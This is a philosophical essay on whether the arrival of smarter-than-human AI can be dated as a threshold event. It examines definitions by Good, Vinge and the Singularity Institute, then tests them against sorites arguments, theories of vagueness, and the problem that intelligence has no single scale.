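# Is smarter-than-human intelligence a matter of degree? Vagueness and the definition of a threshold event

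## How the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence has been defined as an event

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, and several of the writers who popularized the term placed it at the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. But the word has other meanings too. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much discussion of the idea, it can also refer simply to a time when things change very fast.

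Definitions based on greater-than-human intelligence make the singularity a threshold event, one that occurs when some quantity or quality first passes a stated mark. The first mile run in under four minutes was such an event, and a stopwatch was enough to confirm it. "Smarter than human" is a harder mark to apply. The people who proposed it also defined it quite differently, and how well the idea stands up to criticism depends a good deal on which definition is used.

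### Good, Vinge and the Singularity Institute

Many later definitions go back to I. J. Good, a British statistician. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any man, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which each improvement in intelligence produces further improvements, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reproduces this argument. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

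His definition requires the machine to beat every individual human, by a wide margin, at everything intellectual. His argument requires much less, since it relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines. Some later writers noticed this and moved the threshold accordingly.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence in a January 1983 magazine piece, which Danaylov (2012) quotes in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. His fuller 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicts that technology will soon create "entities with greater than human intelligence". It lists four routes: computers that "wake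 up", large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that their users may reasonably be considered superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge drops Good's wide margin and counts any entity with greater than human intelligence. He is less clear about what the event is. He first uses "this event" for the creation of the new intelligence and asks what its consequences will be. A paragraph or so later, the event is the upheaval, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also calls "the superhumanity" the essence of the singularity in one place and "the intellectual runaway" its essence in another. None of this troubled him, presumably because he expected the new minds, the runaway and the failure of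 the old models to arrive almost together. Someone who expects them to arrive years apart has to choose which one to call the event.

The shortest definition came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 1 October 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) announced a new page titled "What is the Singularity?" in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), posted on a blog without attribution, is almost certainly the same text, and it opens with this definition. *The Singularity*, a page on the futurist's website Explaining the Future, credits the Institute with exactly those words.

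The text also defends the choice of smarter-than-human intelligence as the mark of the event. It treats speed as unimportant compared with better thinking, though speed would be easy to measure. Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of the time ran at around two billion cycles a second, and a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds. The text does not use self-improvement as the mark either. It holds that the rise of smarter-than-human intelligence is the key moment because that alone makes the future unlike the past, and that a single such mind would be enough.

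*What is the Singularity?* weakens its definition in two ways. It answers the question of what "smarter-than-human" really means with "We don't know because we're not that smart." It also raises the threshold. By the end, one mind "significantly beyond the humanly possible level" would represent a singularity, which is a much higher standard than a mind smarter than human. Another passage from the Institute, which Nova (2004) copied onto his blog, describes surpassing the upper limit on intelligence that has held since our species arose. An upper limit suggests a comparison with the cleverest person who ever lived, whereas "smarter than human" might suggest only a comparison with an ordinary person.

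Over the next decade, the organisation's definitions moved closer to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) places the crucial point where machines surpass "our ability to design artificial intelligence", the one skill that Good's argument needed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both of the Institute, define the event as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". In MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, AI snowballs once it passes "some threshold level", which need not be the human level.

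### Three schools and three claims

So many versions were in circulation that people began to sort them. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change speeds up further change, so people who expect the next decades to resemble the last will be wrong. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can estimate when technology will cross a threshold such as the creation of AI.

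Yudkowsky assigns Vinge to the event-horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology that improves on those brains will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as smart could predict what a smarter mind will do. Yudkowsky gives the example that anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play at its level.

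Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence-explosion school. Its core idea is a feedback loop in which minds use technology to make smarter minds, which then do the same. The strong claim is that this loop, like a nuclear chain reaction, surges to superintelligence before physical limits stop it. Superintelligence here means intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly all fields.

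Yudkowsky thought that the schools' core claims support one another but that their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending the historical growth of computing power past the creation of smarter-than-human AI. That forecaster is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable, and assuming a steady pace where the intelligence-explosion school expects a sudden increase. Danaylov disagrees with how Vinge is classified and places him equally in the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools. Vinge's remarks about the runaway support Danaylov's classification.

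In the same essay, Yudkowsky sets a useful test for any definition: it is worth arguing over only if something follows from the event it describes. An older document from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky asked what made that point in history interesting, apart from having a name.

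The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related complaint in 1998. He wrote that the word "singularity" could refer to at least three distinct things: extremely fast technological change (which he called verticality), superintelligence, and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was not clear whether all of them belonged to the definition. If change became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but the world afterwards turned out to be predictable, it would be unclear whether the singularity had failed to occur or had occurred and Vinge had been wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called this question purely verbal, but wanted it settled so that people would not talk past one another.

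Whether or not the question is merely verbal, the answer changes the date of the event. If the definition requires all of Bostrom's claims, the event happens when the last of them comes true, rather than when the first does. John Smart, a futurist whom Danaylov quotes, required only one condition to be met. He said technology reaches the singularity when it becomes autonomous in its own development, surpasses humans in mental complexity, or improves itself in what looks to people like an instant. He added that whichever came first would soon bring the others.

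People have since begun to announce that the event has happened. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it was under way, though with no single tipping point. A month later Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. Nobody can check either claim without knowing which definition it uses.

### Property, process and observer

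Most of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once the definitions are sorted by what marks the event.

A property definition places the event at the first system that is smarter than humans. Only the system's own abilities count, so later events cannot change the date. The Institute's short definition is the clearest example. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is also of this kind, because he infers that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion but does not make the explosion part of the definition.

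A process definition places the event at the point where improvement in intelligence becomes self-sustaining. The Institute's 2011 plan and the intelligence-explosion school both define the event this way. The system's level of intelligence at that point matters only insofar as it keeps the process going.

An observer definition places the event at a change in what people can know. In the version Vinge made famous, the event occurs when people can no longer predict what comes next. Another version could place it at the point when suitable observers can tell that something smarter than them now exists. Either way, the date depends on who the observers are, and a better-informed group might put it earlier or later than everyone else.

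These marks do not always occur together. A machine might be smarter than any person and still find no way to improve itself, which would give the property without the process. A machine superb at designing AI but poor at most other things might start the process without having the property, at least if "smarter" means smarter in all areas. Predictions often fail without any new kind of mind. *What is the Singularity?* points out that people in the fifteenth century could not have predicted the twentieth, although human brains had not changed in between. The new intelligence might also exist for a while before anyone noticed. Vinge expected the trigger to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers responsible, and he imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic.

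Neither of the older classifications matches this sorting exactly. The event-horizon school marks the event by a fact about observers, which it explains by a property. The accelerating-change school doesn't specify what marks the event, so its members have to pick a point on the curve, as Kurzweil did with 2045. According to an archived version of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, he expects machine intelligence to significantly exceed the sum of human brainpower by then, and he does not count earlier advances as the singularity. Bostrom's claims about superintelligence and unpredictability fit the sorting, since superintelligence is a property and unpredictability is a fact about observers. His claim about very fast change doesn't fit exactly, because such change might have causes other than self-sustaining improvement.

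The definitions also differ in whom the new system must surpass, and by how much. Vinge made his wording stricter over the years. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) speaks of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

| Definition | Whom or what the system must surpass | Margin | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, at every intellectual activity | Far | Property |
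| Vinge, 1993 | Humans, not further specified | Any | Property, process and observer in different passages |
| *What is the Singularity?* | Humans; later, the humanly possible level | Any; later, significant | Property |
| Vinge, 2010 | Humans, in every intellectual and creative dimension | Any | Property |
| Singularity Institute, 2011 | Human ability to design AI | Any | Process |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Biological humanity as a whole | Far | Process |
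| Kurzweil, for 2045 | The sum of human brainpower | Significant | Property, with a date read off a trend |

A program that was better than every AI researcher at designing AI, and very bad at everything else, would meet the 2011 standard but not Good's or the one Vinge gave in 2010.

### Gradable, vague, ambiguous or hard to check

Critics who call "smarter than human" unclear may have any of several complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

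A word is gradable if it can apply to a greater or lesser degree. "Late" is gradable because one passenger can be later than another, but it can still have a sharp boundary. If the train leaves at nine, a passenger who reaches the platform a second after nine is late, and so is one who arrives at noon. Something can therefore come in degrees and still begin at a definite moment.

A vague word has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and it has no evident sharp boundary. For example, three people in a square are not a crowd and three thousand are, but it is hard to say whether twenty-five are, even when we know the exact number.

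A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place that lends money, and a speaker can clear up the confusion by saying which they meant. Some questions have a definite answer that is just hard to check. A sealed jar either holds more than a thousand coins or it doesn't, even if no one has counted them.

Intelligence comes in degrees on anyone's account, and both halves of the phrase "smarter than human" are ambiguous. "Human" may mean a typical person, the best person in each field or humanity working together, with or without tools. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Years later, a commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft*, an explanation of the singularity posted online for feedback, objected that comparing machines with unaided humans was beside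 the point, because people had not designed computers on their own for decades. "Smarter" can likewise mean faster or better. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for something more profound. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

People may also simply not know that the event has happened. A laboratory could already have a system that clearly qualifies under some agreed meaning, but not know it until it has better tests.

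Bostrom defined superintelligence as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds". This settles whether the comparison is with typical people or with the best, but Wilks (2019), a computer scientist critical of Bostrom's warnings, notes that Bostrom conceded the definition was still vague. Vinge (2005) allowed for vagueness in timing too, saying in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that the exact beginning and end of a slow transition lasting years might be "a matter of debate".

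The greyscale objection is that "smarter than human" applies by degrees, as "crowd" does, so no system is definitely the first to which it applies. If that is right, an event defined as the arrival of the first smarter-than-human system has no definite moment, or does not exist.

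## The objection that there is no moment of crossing

The greyscale objection applies the sorites paradox to machines. The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap", and the first version of the paradox probably goes back to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into a heap. It appears to follow that a million grains don't make a heap either.

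The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for an argument of this kind. The cases must form a series ordered by whatever determines whether the word applies, such as the number of grains. Neighbouring cases must differ only very slightly. The word must clearly apply at one end of the series and clearly not apply at the other.

"Smarter than human" seems to meet these conditions. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, each so slightly more capable than the last that nobody comparing the two could tell which was better. System 1 is a spelling checker. System 1,000 outdoes the best human experts in every field by a wide margin. Suppose everyone has agreed whom "human" refers to, so that nobody is mixing up typical people with the best ones. Suppose also that a single scale captures capability, which is a large assumption when there are many abilities to weigh.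 The argument then runs as follows:

1. System 1 is not smarter than human.
2. For every number n from 1 to 999, if system n is not smarter than human, then system n + 1 is not smarter than human either.
3. Therefore, system 1,000 is not smarter than human.

Premise 1 is obvious. Premise 2 relies on what philosophers call tolerance, the supposed rule that a small enough difference never changes whether a word applies. The conclusion follows after 999 applications of premise 2. But the conclusion is false, because system 1,000 is clearly smarter than human.

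The argument also works in reverse. System 1,000 is smarter than human, and taking away an imperceptible amount of capability can't change that, so the spelling checker is smarter than human too.

The obvious response is to reject premise 2. For a similar argument about childhood, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports a reason to do so, from the logician George Boolos, that doesn't depend on the paradox. Here, his point is that premise 2 implies that if system 1 is not smarter than human, neither is system 1,000, and nobody believes that.

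However, if premise 2 is false, then by the ordinary rules of logic there is some number n such that system n is not smarter than human and system n + 1 is. This is the moment of crossing that the objection denies. The same 1,000 systems therefore seem to support arguments both for and against the existence of a line.

### What a critic can conclude

A critic might take the argument to show that nothing is ever smarter than human, that the crossing has no exact date, or that the crossing does not matter. The argument supports some of these claims much better than others, though they are easy to confuse.

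The argument's literal conclusion is closest to the claim that nothing is ever smarter than human. The series could continue to system 1,000,000 and the same reasoning would apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler accepted conclusions of this sort in 1979. They held that vague words such as "heap", "bald" and "rich" apply to nothing. To avoid contradiction, they had to accept the arguments that run in one direction and reject those that run in the other. Someone who accepted both would have to say that everyone is rich and that no one is.

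This position is consistent, but it isn't much use to a critic of the singularity, because it isn't specific to machines. Unger concluded that, strictly speaking, there were no children. By the same reasoning there would presumably be no humans, since "human" is also vague, and so no machine could be smarter than a human.

Nothing in the argument is about importance, so the critic needs another premise to conclude that the crossing does not matter. That premise might be that if no single step matters, then all the steps together don't matter, which is a familiar mistake. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives the examples of someone who never does an unwelcome task because it could always just as well wait until tomorrow, and a dieter who gets heavier because they don't care about the weight that one more chocolate will add. Similarly, someone could be indifferent between any two neighbouring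 systems and still care a great deal whether the world contains system 1 or system 1,000.

A weaker conclusion does follow. If systems 499 and 500 would have practically the same effects, the step between them is unimportant, even if it is the step at which "smarter than human" begins to apply.

The argument does support the claim that the crossing has no exact date. Nobody can point to the step in the series where the phrase starts to apply, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would help, since everyone may already know exactly what each system can do. But this might be because there is no such step or because nobody can find it. The critic can't use premise 2 to decide between these explanations, since that premise led to the absurd conclusion.

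The claim also depends on which systems people build. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, distinguishes words that have borderline cases from words that merely could have them. If every man had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would have no borderline cases, but it would still be vague in the sense that it could have some. Similarly, if developers went straight from system 300 to system 800, "smarter than human" would be as vague as before, but system 800 would definitely be the first system it applied to. The objection therefore works only if some real systems fall in the middle of the range. From here on, suppose that they do, that the phrase clearly fails to apply up to system 400, and that it clearly applies from system 600 onwards.

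### Epistemicism: a first system that nobody can identify

Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular theories of vagueness. The three theories differ on how to understand the sentence "There was a first smarter-than-human system."

In its broadest sense, vagueness is a kind of uncertainty. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of a vague memory of a trip, which leaves a person unsure what the trip involved. Epistemicists think the vagueness of words is also a kind of ignorance. Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, argues that removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, although nobody can know which grain.

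For machines, this means that one of the 1,000 systems was the first to be smarter than human. Say it was system 537. Premise 2 is false because it fails at exactly one place, between systems 536 and 537. Since system 537 was created at a definite time, the crossing has an exact date, but nobody will ever know it.

*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1995) argues that anyone who claims there is a sharp line must explain why people should believe it exists and why they can't find it.

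Williamson holds that a word's meaning depends on how people use it. On his account, the line for "smarter than human" falls where it does because of how speakers are disposed to apply the phrase. Nobody could survey all those dispositions, and nobody knows how they combine to fix a line.

Williamson explains our ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose an expert correctly judges that system 537 is smarter than human. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes why, for Williamson, this isn't knowledge. An unnoticeably small shift in how people used the phrase "smarter than human" could easily have put the line at system 538. The expert would then have said the same words and been wrong, so the expert was right by luck. The same expert can know that system 700 is smarter than human, because no small shift in use would have changed that.

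The threshold can therefore move. If people use "smarter-than-human" differently in 2026 than they did in 2002, the first system to qualify by 2026 standards may not be the first by 2002 standards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the theory's defenders admit it is intuitively implausible. It involves unknowable lines that depend, in some unknowable way, on patterns of use that nobody can fully know. Systems in the middle of the range pose another problem. If speakers are just as reluctant to call system 500 smarter than human as they are to deny it, their usage doesn't seem to favour either answer. Williamson replies that a claim is false when nothing makes it true, so a tie counts against calling the system smarter than human. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply works, and it is not obvious why a tie should count against "smarter than human" rather than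 against "at or below human level".

Another objection is that people can't form the attitudes that a hidden line would call for. The philosopher Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold into being old. It would be just as odd for an engineer who knew everything last night's upgrade could do to wonder whether it was the one that crossed the line.

Epistemicists reply by imagining someone who bets, for each of the 999 steps, that the line does not fall there. System 1 is not smarter than human and system 1,000 is, so this person must lose one of the bets, even if nobody can say which. If so, being confident about each step shouldn't make us confident about all of them together. But this assumes that one of the bets definitely loses, and someone who thinks there is no sharp line won't accept that.

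### Supervaluationism: a first, but no particular first

Fine holds that vagueness is a deficiency of meaning. People have never decided exactly how capable a system must be to count as smarter than human, and they could make the phrase precise in many ways without changing what is already settled. On this view, called supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on all of these ways of making it precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither true nor false.

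Any way of making "smarter than human" precise must follow certain rules. If system 500 counts as smarter than human, so must system 501, just as a man with fewer hairs than a bald man must also be bald. Fine calls such links penumbral connections. If systems up to 400 clearly don't count and systems from 600 on clearly do, this rule leaves 200 ways to draw the line, with the first smarter-than-human system anywhere from 401 to 600.

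Each of those 200 ways of drawing the line makes some system the first, so "There was a first smarter-than-human system" is true. But "System 500 was the first" is true on one of them and false on the other 199, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for every other candidate. Supervaluationists say that a sharp line would require a statement like this about some particular system to be true, and no such statement is true.

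Premise 2 comes out false, and Fine suggests why it nonetheless looks true. Any particular line seems arbitrary, but he points out that this has nothing to do with vagueness. It would seem equally arbitrary for one particular straw to break a camel's back, yet some straw does. Premise 2 also looks true partly because the step that makes it false changes each time the line moves, so we can't point to any one step.

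Supervaluationists seem to give an answer and then take it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a concern about the supervaluationist's "ontological honesty". A supervaluationist asserts that there was a first smarter-than-human system but, when asked about it, adds that there wasn't really a sharp threshold. A critic of the singularity could reasonably reply that this concedes that there was no moment of crossing.

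Supervaluationism also has odd consequences for reasoning. "Either system 500 is smarter than human or it isn't" is true, even though neither half is true. And showing that a claim isn't true is no longer enough to show that it is false. Fine accepted such results because he thought no other theory could respect all the penumbral connections. That is a serious argument for the theory, but it does little to help someone who wants to know when the crossing happened.

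### Degree theories: small doubts that add up

A careful author can believe every sentence in her book but also believe, because she knows she is fallible, that the book contains a mistake. A natural explanation is that she is slightly unsure of each sentence and that the doubts add up. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, asks whether this explanation also helps with the sorites paradox, as Edgington thinks.

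The mathematics comes from Ernest Adams, who showed that in a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) can't be greater than the sum of the premises' improbabilities. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.9, their improbabilities add up to 1, so a valid argument from them can have a conclusion with a probability of 0.

Edgington applies the same arithmetic to vagueness, but replaces probabilities with "verities". These measure how close a claim is to being clearly true, from 0 (clearly false) to 1 (clearly true).

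Suppose the verity of "System n is not smarter than human" falls evenly from 1 for system 1 to 0 for system 1,000. The verity of the claim that the line falls between two particular neighbours is the size of the drop between them, about 0.001. The claim that the line does *not* fall there therefore has a verity of about 0.999, which is why each of the 999 steps seems acceptable. But the 999 shortfalls add up to 1, which is enough for the argument to reach a clearly false conclusion.

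The drop need not be spread evenly across the steps. If it all happens between systems 400 and 600, the steps outside that range contribute nothing, and the 200 steps inside it could contribute 0.005 each, for the same total of 1.

The line can fall at only one step, so the verities of the different possibilities add up. "There was a first smarter-than-human system" therefore has a verity of 1, even though "System 500 was the first" has a verity of only about 0.001 if the drop is spread evenly across the steps.

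Other degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees, and they calculate the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. One common rule gives "A and B" the value of the less true part and "A or B" the value of the truer part. The results are quite different, as the table shows for an even drop across all 1,000 systems.

| Statement | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Edgington's verities | Degrees of truth, on the common rule |
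|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was a first smarter-than-human system | True | True | 1 | About 0.5 |
| System 500 was the first | True or false, but nobody can know which | Neither true nor false | About 0.001 | About 0.5 |
| System 500 is smarter than human and system 501 is not | False | False | 0 | About 0.5 |
| System 500 is smarter than human or it is not | True | True, though neither half is | 1 | About 0.5 |

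The common rule makes it half true that system 500 is smarter than human and system 501 is not. That can't be right, because system 501 is the more capable of the two. Fine raised the same objection using a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and red" is false, even though "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each indefinite. Edgington's theory avoids this problem by making the value of a combined statement depend on how its parts are related as well as on their separate values.

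Keefe's main objection to Edgington concerns premise 2 as a general claim. Each of the 999 single steps has a verity of nearly 1, which explains why people accept them. But the general claim that no step ever makes the difference has a verity of 0, and people find it just as convincing. Edgington regards the long version of the argument, with its many separate premises, as the basic one. Keefe replies that nobody comes to believe the general claim by checking hundreds of steps. People think that such a small difference couldn't matter, and that thought supports the general claim directly. The greyscale objection fits this description well, since it starts from a general thought about degrees and doesn't depend on a list of steps.

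Edgington also doesn't say where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities, as Decock and Douven (2017) note. They suggest that verities derive from how our concepts relate to one another. Even so, it would be hard to explain to an engineer why system 500 should get a verity of 0.5 and not 0.48.

### Where the borderline cases begin

The range of borderline cases has no sharp edges either, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. So far the borderline cases have started right after system 400, but that number would be hard to defend against someone who preferred 398. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, the borderline between day and night. It is as unclear when twilight begins as when night does.

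There is a sorites argument for "borderline" as well, and it works in the same way. Someone who gives up on dating the first smarter-than-human system therefore can't date the first borderline one instead and announce that the borderline period began on a certain day.

Epistemicists are fairly comfortable with higher-order vagueness. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, says that his explanation of our ignorance predicts it. If knowledge needs a margin for error, so does knowledge about where the clear cases stop.

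The other theories have more trouble. Supervaluationists need a list of the acceptable ways to draw the line, but "acceptable" is itself vague. Fine's solution was to allow different acceptable lists, then different acceptable collections of lists, and so on without end. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury concluded that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Degree theorists seem to need a last system for which "smarter than human" has a value of exactly 0, and then a sharp line between every value and the next.

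Sceptics about higher-order vagueness point out that nobody talks about "borderline borderline cases". Its defenders reply that people also avoid repeating "million", as in "a million million", and that such repetitions are confusing but meaningful.

Fine has since moved to a more radical position, that no case is borderline in itself. Someone who judges every system in the series has to suspend judgment somewhere, but there is no particular system about which they have to do so. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask which systems are borderline without specifying a range of cases.

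### Other events without a first moment

A natural reply is that many real events have no exact starting point. Dawn comes gradually, but it does get light. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but Britain was not an industrial country in 1700 and was one in 1900. Any ordinary classification of animals puts parents and their offspring in the same species, yet modern humans have ancestors that were clearly not human, and biologists accept that our species had an origin.

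A historian can say some quite exact things about events like these. Suppose system 400 appeared in March 2030 and system 600 in June 2033. Then the crossing had not happened by the end of February 2030, and it had happened by the end of June 2033. Anything that took place in 2029 came before it. If someone doubts that system 400 is clearly below the threshold, the historian can use system 300 instead and give an earlier date. Safe dates can therefore be found even though higher-order vagueness prevents anyone from finding the narrowest possible ones.

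Other questions, such as whether the crossing came before or after an election in 2031, have no settled answer. If the epistemicists are right, there is an answer, but nobody can know it. According to the philosopher Bernard Williams, the Greek historian Thucydides invented the idea that any two events happened either at the same time or one before the other. That idea is hard to apply when one event is vague and the other falls in the middle of it. Similarly, if two companies both released systems in the borderline range, nobody could say which got there first.

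People can give different dates without disagreeing about any fact about the systems. The philosopher Diana Raffman holds that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places. Going down through the ages of ballerinas, one competent speaker might stop calling them old at 33 and another at 32, and neither would be mistaken. The Collison brothers dated the singularity to 1 January 2026. If they meant the first smarter-than-human system, and the best systems of that time were borderline cases, their date might be permissible in this sense. But so would other dates, and the brothers couldn't claim that someone who chose one of those was wrong.

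This vagueness is usually harmless. Williamson (2016) points out that people get along well enough using "heap" on the basis of casual impressions. It matters when the local council charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in public, because the fine may depend on what "heap" means. A bet, contract or treaty that took effect when someone created smarter-than-human intelligence would raise the same problem.

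Dawn and the Industrial Revolution are imperfect comparisons because neither depends on anything being the first of its kind. Historians can treat the Industrial Revolution as a period without losing anything. The debate about which book was the first is a closer parallel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical historian who gets tired of this debate and shows that "book" is vague by lining up a series from early non-books to ordinary books. It would be reasonable to stop arguing about which book came first, but silly to conclude that there are no books or that their invention made no difference.

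### The fallacy of gray

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Fallacy of Gray*, in effect gives a short version of the same reply. The essay, which isn't about machine intelligence, criticizes people who notice that nothing is perfectly certain, or that nobody is perfectly good, and then treat all the imperfect cases as equal. LessWrong's *Fallacy of Gray* defines the mistake, roughly, as thinking that because nothing is certain, everything is equally uncertain. Both pages open with an exchange from Marc Stiegler's novel *David's Sling*, in which one character says that the world is all grey and so no one is better than anyone else. The other replies that he has merely replaced a two-colour view with a one-colour view.

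Someone commits this fallacy if they argue that because intelligence is a matter of degree, the difference between system 1 and system 1,000 is unreal or uninteresting. Yudkowsky answers by comparing systems at different levels of capability. System 1,000 is far more capable than system 600, which is far more capable than system 400, and these comparisons are exact enough to plan around even though no line divides the systems.

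This is a good answer to critics who say that the crossing does not matter or that nothing could ever be smarter than human. It does not answer a critic who says only that the crossing has no exact date. That critic already believes there are only lighter and darker shades, and can agree that some greys are much darker than others.

So a defender of the objection can still maintain that the word "first" is too strong, and that anyone who attaches great importance to the first smarter-than-human system has to explain why it would matter so much more than the one before it. The Singularity Institute held that a single smarter-than-human mind would be enough to make the future unlike the past. Suppose that mind was system 500. System 499 was so similar that nobody could tell the two apart, and it is very hard to believe that system 500 would transform the world when system 499 would have left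 it much as it was. Either the effects on the world also increase by degrees, in which case it would be more useful to ask how much change each increase in capability brings, or something other than being smarter than human makes the difference.

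## The view that there is no single scale to cross

Unlike "tall", the phrase "taller than her mother" is not vague. If a growing girl becomes taller than her mother, nobody notices the moment, because another millimetre makes no visible difference, but a careful enough measurement would find it.

The best reply to the greyscale objection is that "smarter than human" is a comparative too. The sorites argument about the 1,000 systems relied on tolerance, and tolerance fails for comparisons of height. Constantinescu (2016) points out in *Vague Comparisons* that if two people are exactly the same height and one gains a millimetre, that person is now taller. The argument also assumed that everyone had agreed whom "human" refers to and that a single scale captured capability. If so, humans sit at some point on that scale, the first system above it is the first smarter-than-human system, and finding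 that system is only a problem of measurement. These simplifying assumptions are therefore a good reason to reject the argument's second premise.

Hard cases of "taller than" don't help the critic. Constantinescu imagines a man who is slightly taller than his friend if the mole on top of his head counts, and slightly shorter if it doesn't. The uncertainty is about what counts as the man's height, and it disappears once someone decides whether moles count. Similarly, testers might disagree about whether to let an AI system use a web browser. They should settle that before the test, but their disagreement doesn't make "smarter than" vague.

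To keep the objection alive, the critic has to deny that there is a single scale.

### Why "smarter than" may still be vague

Some comparatives, unlike "taller than", depend on more than one measurement. Constantinescu compares pictures of Gandhi and Churchill from the late 1920s, when both men were clearly bald. Gandhi had short, thin hair spread fairly evenly over his scalp. Churchill's was longer and thicker but left empty patches. Someone could count the hairs, measure their thickness and work out how much scalp they covered, and still not know who was balder, because nothing determines how much extra thickness makes up for a given loss of coverage.

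Even "balder than" has a sorites paradox. We could photograph the young Churchill with a full head of hair, then again after each hair he loses, until none is left. Gandhi is clearly balder than Churchill in the first photograph and clearly not balder than Churchill in the last, but no single lost hair seems to change whether Gandhi is balder.

Constantinescu puts "intelligent" in the same group as "bald" and gives a simplified case with two abilities. Cee scores 97 on a numerical test and 52 on a verbal one. Dee scores 75 on both. Dee's total is higher, 150 to 149, but that is hardly a reason to call her more intelligent, since nobody has shown that a mark on one test is equivalent to a mark on the other.

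Defining "intelligent" precisely wouldn't help. Suppose everyone agreed that a person is intelligent if and only if they score at least 51 on both tests. Cee and Dee would both qualify, and it would be as unclear as before which was more intelligent. A sharper definition of intelligence could therefore rescue the idea of a threshold event only if it included a rule for comparing mixed results.

People may also disagree about whether an ability counts at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that seeing objects in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues all seem to take intelligence. It is much less clear that they belong in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Suppose a series of robots match humans on every ability that clearly counts but range from slightly to vastly better than humans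 at grasping. If it is unsettled whether grasping counts, every robot in the series is a borderline case, including the one that grasps best. Constantinescu calls this criterial vagueness. The borderline cases don't gradually give way to clear ones, so deciding whether grasping counts would resolve the vagueness, but waiting for better robots would not.

### Which humans?

The comparison with height also needs a fixed human level to compare against. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) calls this comparison class ill-defined, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities.

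Whether a system counts as smarter than human can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose the median person scores 60 on each of three abilities, the best all-rounder scores 90, 85 and 80, and three different specialists hold the record scores of 98, 97 and 99. A system that scores 95, 90 and 85 beats the median person and the best all-rounder on every ability but falls short of all three records. Years could pass between the first system to beat the all-rounder and the first to beat all three specialists.

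Each option also has its own problems. Perhaps nobody is exactly average at everything. Finding the single most intelligent person would require ranking people with different strengths, which is the same problem as ranking people against machines. Taking the best person in each field avoids that problem but produces a composite that describes no one.

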